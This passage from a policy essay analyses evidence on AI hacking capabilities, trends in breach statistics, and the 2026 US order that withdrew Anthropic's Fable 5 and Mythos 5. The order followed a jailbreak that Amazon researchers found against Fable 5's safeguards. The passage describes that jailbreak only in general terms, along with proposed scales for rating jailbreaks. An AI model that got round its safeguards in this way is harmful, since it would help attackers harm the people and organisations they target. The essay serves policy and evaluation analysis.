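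Todd's explanation supports part of the case against excessive doubt. Progress had sped up in 2024, but Todd wasn't sure the faster trend would last, so many of the forecasts assumed a rate between the old one and the new one. The faster trend continued. Forecasters on AI hacking face the same choice between a slower long-term trend and a faster recent one, and Todd's results are a reason to put more weight on the recent trend.

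Todd's examples are limited evidence that scepticism about particular studies causes forecasters to underestimate progress. They concern mathematics, time horizons and other general measures, not hacking, and Todd chose which ones to discuss. One burst of progress in AI could also explain most of the misses. As with results from a shared benchmark, a dozen misses with one cause are much weaker evidence than a dozen separate ones.

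One exception was that Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

### The case that capability scores overpredict harm

The opposing view starts from that exception and holds that high scores have repeatedly not led to a matching rise in damage. The best recent evidence comes from American data breaches. *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that the non-profit Privacy Rights Clearinghouse counted 1,969 separate breaches in the first half of 2026, about 10% fewer than a year earlier. Official breach reports fell by 16%. In the same half-year, Mythos Preview exploited ten times as many ExploitGym vulnerabilities as Opus 4.6. A forecaster who assumed that harm rises in proportion to such scores would have been badly wrong.

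Attack methods have also changed less than the scores. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) describes research released around the Black Hat security conference in August, which found that AI increased the speed and scale of attacks without replacing existing methods. One security executive said that successful attacks still usually start with a stolen login or a convincing request for money. An AI that writes browser exploits adds little to such an attack.

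But the breach figures are a poor guide to the second half of 2026. They end in June, when few people outside Project Glasswing had access to Mythos Preview, and victims can take months to discover and report a breach. Only 21 states publish the reports they receive. An attack on Canvas, an education platform that serves more than 8,000 institutions, produced just 15 filings.

Other counts went up. Criminal leak sites named 7,561 organisations in the first nine months of 2026, around 40% more than in the same period of 2025, though part of that rise could be because fewer victims are paying to stay off the sites. CISA added 246 entries to its catalogue of vulnerabilities under attack by the end of September, one more than in all of 2025. None of these counts measures how much of the change AI caused.

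The newest reports point to a sharper rise. BNN Bloomberg's *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Cybersecurity Response Capacity Tightens as October Incident Volumes Rise* (2026) both appeared on 30 November. The EconoTimes article reports that the security firm Sygnia saw three times as many attacks in October as a year earlier, while some other firms stayed near last year's levels. The two articles may draw on the same reporting, so forecasters shouldn't count them as two confirmations. A single firm's total can also triple because it gains customers. Hackmageddon's *October 2026 Cyber Attacks Statistics* (2026) lists 438 incidents for the month, but forecasters can't use that count without the figure for the previous October.

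Forecasters should not convert a benchmark score directly into a forecast of harm, as the opposing side argues. But they also should not assume that harm will stay low, because the falling numbers mostly predate the spread of the strongest models, and several later numbers are rising. A forecast of harm for 2027 should start from recent counts of harm, such as the 40% growth in leak-site victims, and leave more room above that trend than below it. As freely available models catch up, many more attackers may soon have abilities that only a few had in April 2026.

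## How regulators should weight the evidence

Forecasters can easily revise a probability when better evidence arrives, but regulators have to choose whether to act, and either choice can do harm. They therefore need stronger evidence for more burdensome measures. A vague warning can justify faster patching, but recalling a model that many people use requires tests that outsiders can check. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models without publishing any such test.

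### What policymakers are given

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is the broadest summary written for governments. More than 100 experts contributed to it. It came out in February, covers evidence published before December 2025 and makes no policy recommendations.

The report marks a reference as "industry-affiliated" with an asterisk if a for-profit AI company published it or if more than half of its authors work for such a company. The section on cyberattacks cites 92 sources, of which 32 (35%) have an asterisk.

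Independent evidence is scarcest on real attacks. Industry sources, marked with an asterisk, make up 11 of the 14 sources in that table (79%), compared with 21 of the other 78 (27%). The three independent sources in the table cover phishing and influence campaigns, so a regulator who ignored industry sources would have no evidence from it on data theft or on how attackers develop their tools.

The asterisk is also a poor guide to conflicts of interest. The withdrawn MIT ransomware paper had four authors, two of whom worked for a security company. It would not have needed an asterisk, because a university published it and company employees did not make up more than half of its authors.

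Nor does a missing asterisk mean that a claim is right. Bengio and colleagues credit a single AI agent with two results in one competition: finding 77% of the flaws in real software, and ranking in the top 5% among more than 400 teams, most of them human. Neither source cited for the 77% has an asterisk, but the claim combines two contests:

- The 77% comes from a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the seven finalists' systems together found 54 of 70 planted vulnerabilities. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), organisers later corrected the total to 63, which raises the share to 86%.
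- The "top 5%" appears to come from a capture-the-flag contest with 400 teams, described by Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*.

The 77% is therefore too low for the seven systems combined. It is also a poor guide to any one of them, because DARPA's announcement doesn't give the winner's own count. The figure covers only the planted flaws. The systems found 18 others, and no one knows how many more there were in the software.

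Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the larger gaps. They write that contamination can inflate benchmark scores and weak elicitation can lower them. They also say that incident reports are rarely enough to attribute a trend to AI with confidence, and that it remains uncertain whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of attacks.

Some of their conclusions quickly became outdated. They wrote that AI could not yet carry out cyberattacks autonomously, which was a fair reading of the evidence from 2025. A minister who relied on that conclusion in June 2026 would have been using evidence at least six months old. At the recent rate, the time horizon doubles about every six months.

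### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only trusted partners in Project Glasswing could use it.

Three days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign national access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

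The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials in the day before the order.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out that the government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. The fullest public accounts of Amazon's report come from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed it. In the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, Moussouris said that the researchers had used already published vulnerabilities and code with deliberately planted flaws, and that they had found nothing new in real software.

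Anthropic then ran the same tasks on weaker models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's report also included one exploit demonstration, which all eight models Anthropic tried could reproduce.

If those results are right, Amazon's demonstration was weak evidence that the jailbreak had unlocked dangerous new abilities, because a much less capable model would have produced the same output. Anthropic had a stake in the result because it wanted the order lifted, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison on publicly available models. However, the comparison covers only what Amazon demonstrated, so it doesn't rule out that a more persistent attacker could have got further with the same technique.

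A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials instead faulted Anthropic for dismissing the problem when it should have fixed it or paused access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government had given the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic later trained a filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often.

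The evidence for ending the order was nearly as thin as the evidence for imposing it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter of 26 June that cites "significant progress" and lets a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. In a statement quoted by the Miami Herald, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" but gave no findings. Anthropic reports that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, it is unclear why the old safeguards were grounds for a recall.

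Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile. Officials may still have had good reasons for the order, perhaps from intelligence or from the other companies that called. Outsiders can't tell, and they shouldn't take secrecy as a sign that the evidence was strong or weak. Even full disclosure would not show whether the order prevented an attack, because nobody can observe what would have happened in those 19 days if the models had stayed online.

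### A classified benchmark

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that told agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI cyber capabilities within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the models go to other trusted partners. The text states that it creates no licensing requirement, and it cites no test or incident to support its measures.

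According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it.

A classified benchmark has an advantage because its answers are unlikely to end up in a model's training data, but outsiders can't check the benchmark. Researchers found the scoring errors in CVE-Bench because they could inspect the test. If the NSA's benchmark has similar errors, the public may never learn that the agency designated the wrong models. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it has its own uses for early access.

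The government could reduce this problem without revealing any tasks. It could publish the number of tasks, the attempts and token budget allowed, and the scores of human experts. It could also have a second agency with security clearance check the scoring.

### A warning without data

On 22 June 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) published a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. It predicts that AI will fundamentally transform attack and defence, and adds that "the timeline is not years, it is months." It cites no data, study or model.

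The heads of six agencies signed the warning, but the agencies share intelligence, so their signatures don't count as six independent confirmations. The prediction is also too vague to score because it doesn't define a transformation or specify the number of months. Britain's later report of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks is consistent with the warning, but so are many less dramatic outcomes.

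The advice that follows is much easier to defend. The agencies tell organisations to take unneeded systems offline, install patches faster, replace unsupported software, limit who has access and rehearse for a break-in. The agencies say these actions are "not new". Most organisations would benefit from them even if the warning about AI turned out to be exaggerated.

### How companies turn scores into thresholds

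AI companies face a similar decision each time they release a model. Most of the large ones have a framework that defines dangerous levels of ability, names tests for them, and sets out the safeguards that apply at each level.

Under its framework, OpenAI rates a model "High" for cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating at scale. A model could do this by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out.

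The rating is thus a decision about safeguards rather than a finding about the model. A regulator who cited it as proof that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate whole attacks would misread it. Companies had already applied the same reasoning to biology. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic added safeguards to models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.

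This approach suits saturated tests, which can't rule out that a model has reached the threshold. Its weakness is that the company chooses the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results. Before testing starts, a regulator should ask what result would lead the company to conclude that a model is below the threshold. If no result would, the tests don't affect the decision.

### What a measure costs and how much proof it needs

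A measure is worth taking if:

probability that the threat is real × loss the measure would then avoid > cost of the measure

Dividing both sides by the avoided loss gives the lowest probability that justifies acting:

minimum probability = cost ÷ avoided loss

Suppose a hospital can speed up its patching for $20,000 a year, and doing so would avoid a $1 million loss if AI-driven attacks increase as the Five Eyes agencies predict. The spending is worthwhile if the probability of that increase is at least 2% ($20,000 ÷ $1 million). A warning from agencies with access to intelligence is enough to justify a probability that high, even without supporting evidence. The hospital can also return to its old schedule if the warning proves wrong.

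In another invented example, withdrawing a widely used model costs users $25 million a day, including the harm to defenders who lose a tool for finding flaws. Leaving it online causes $100 million of damage a day if a jailbreak is dangerous. Withdrawal is then justified only if the probability that the jailbreak is dangerous is at least 25%.

Regulators can also test the claim before deciding, by checking whether the jailbreak gives attackers anything that weaker models don't. Suppose the test takes two days, is always right, and has a negligible cost. The next table shows the expected net benefit over 20 days, compared with doing nothing.

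| Chance that the jailbreak is dangerous | Withdraw for 20 days | Test for 2 days, withdraw only if dangerous | Withdraw during the test, continue only if dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$300 million | +$135 million | +$105 million |
| 40% | +$300 million | +$540 million | +$570 million |

At a probability of 10%, for example, an immediate 20-day withdrawal costs $500 million and avoids an expected $200 million of damage. Testing first gives a 10% chance of an 18-day withdrawal that saves a net $75 million a day, for an expected net saving of $135 million.

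Testing improves the outcome in both rows. The probability matters only for deciding whether to take the model offline during the test. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was such a test, and officials could have asked CAISI to run it before ordering an indefinite withdrawal.

If the possible damage were much larger, at $10 billion a day, the minimum probability would fall to 0.25%, and an immediate withdrawal would make sense even on weak evidence. Irreversible decisions also need special care. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Delaying an open-weight release for a few weeks of testing can therefore be worthwhile even if the probability of harm is too low to justify recalling Fable 5.

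Regulators need to estimate how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already do. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, has proposed a scale that rates jailbreaks on how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little effort they need and how easy they are to obtain. The first criterion is close to uplift, so it is a sensible basis for a decision.

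Judging a model by how much it adds to existing tools leaves a loophole. Those tools include other companies' models, so the baseline rises with every release. Each company could truthfully say that its jailbroken model adds little to what competitors already offer, while the abilities available to attackers keep growing. Regulators could close the loophole by also comparing each model with a fixed set of older ones.

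### Should binding rules wait for better evidence?

Some policymakers want stronger evidence before they impose binding rules. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, objecting that it was not informed by an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. Rules based on poor tests may restrict the wrong models, and they can be hard to remove. In cybersecurity they can also hurt defenders, who use AI to find the same flaws attackers look for. The Fable 5 order, for example, cut off defenders over a demonstration that older models could apparently reproduce.

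*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that a high standard of proof favours inaction. The available evidence is biased because companies control access to their models and decide what to publish, and researchers tend to study harms that are familiar and easy to measure. The paper compares calls to wait for more evidence with the tobacco industry's use of scientific doubt to delay regulation. It recommends that the first rules produce information, for example through risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

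Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, start from the view that evidence should guide policy but make similar recommendations. They argue that policy should also help produce evidence faster by encouraging testing before release, requiring more disclosure and protecting outside researchers who look for faults. Casper and Bommasani both belonged to the writing group of the International AI Safety Report, so the two positions are closer than the public debate can suggest.

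The evidence on cyber capabilities supports Casper and colleagues' point that AI companies control the information. Almost everything known about the 2025 espionage campaign, for example, comes from Anthropic's logs. The evidence gives less support to the comparison with tobacco companies, which hid the dangers of their product. AI companies have often publicised their models' hacking abilities, sometimes because they had a commercial interest in doing so. A regulator who assumed that companies always understate danger would adjust for bias in the wrong direction.

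The remaining disagreement is about burdensome restrictions, such as recalls or mandatory approval before release. Casper and colleagues' argument is a good reason not to demand proof before requiring disclosure, which burdens developers little. It is a weaker reason to impose a burdensome restriction, because missing evidence leaves the probability of harm uncertain without making it high. But if those who prefer to wait also oppose disclosure rules, they may never get the evidence they are waiting for.

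### Requirements that would improve the evidence

Five requirements would address most of the faults in published tests. The last column compares them with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can sign the code voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Requirement | Example of the problem | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| State the checkpoint, token budget and number of attempts | Two versions of Mythos Preview had the same name | Partly, through detailed reports to the EU's AI Office |
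| Give outside evaluators access | Outsiders can't check company tests for exposed flags or faulty scoring | Yes, with exceptions |
| Measure people on the same tasks | The Illinois study guessed how long an expert would need | Optional, with human uplift studies among the suggested methods |
| Set a date for retesting | An agent overtook RAND's trial within four weeks | Updates at least every six months for a company's most capable models |
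| Declare financial interests | The MIT paper did not mention its funding or board seats | Only indirectly, by asking for independent outside evaluators |

The first requirement should take priority because meeting it takes almost no effort. A company already knows which checkpoint it tested and how many attempts it allowed, and it should report both, along with which scaffold it used and whether safeguards were on. The EU code's main limitation here is that the full reports go to the regulator, while the public may get only a summary. Forecasters and outside researchers also need the test settings, and publishing them would rarely help an attacker.

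Outside access is harder to arrange, because companies have to protect unreleased models and trade secrets. After the June order, Anthropic promised designated government partners earlier access to its models and safeguards, along with staff to help test them. That promise is useful, but it is voluntary and doesn't guarantee that anyone will publish the results. Evaluators should also be free to report results that the company dislikes, which is harder if the company pays them and can choose someone else next time.

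Human baselines take too long to require for every release. RAND's trial ran for about five months, and Lin and colleagues paid ten professionals, which was still too few for a reliable comparison. Requiring a baseline makes more sense when a company claims that its model outperforms people, or when a regulator plans a costly rule that depends on such a comparison.

The EU's six-month interval is too long on its own. Lyptus estimated that time horizons double every 5.7 months, so a model's successor could have twice the time horizon by the next update. Regulators could also require a company to repeat its tests whenever a new model, scaffold or larger budget produces a clear gain on a small fixed set of tasks.

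A declaration of interests should cover funding, board seats, free computing credits and any product the result would help sell. Reviewers could use it to decide what to check first, though it would not show whether a result is right. It would also include cases that the Safety Report's asterisk does not mark.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three proposals before the US Congress, none of which is law. All three would set up government evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would give government evaluators the most access by placing them inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If horizons keep doubling at the recent rate, they would grow about ninefold in that time. Disclosure of checkpoints, budgets and attempts needs far less preparation, so Congress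 could require it much sooner.
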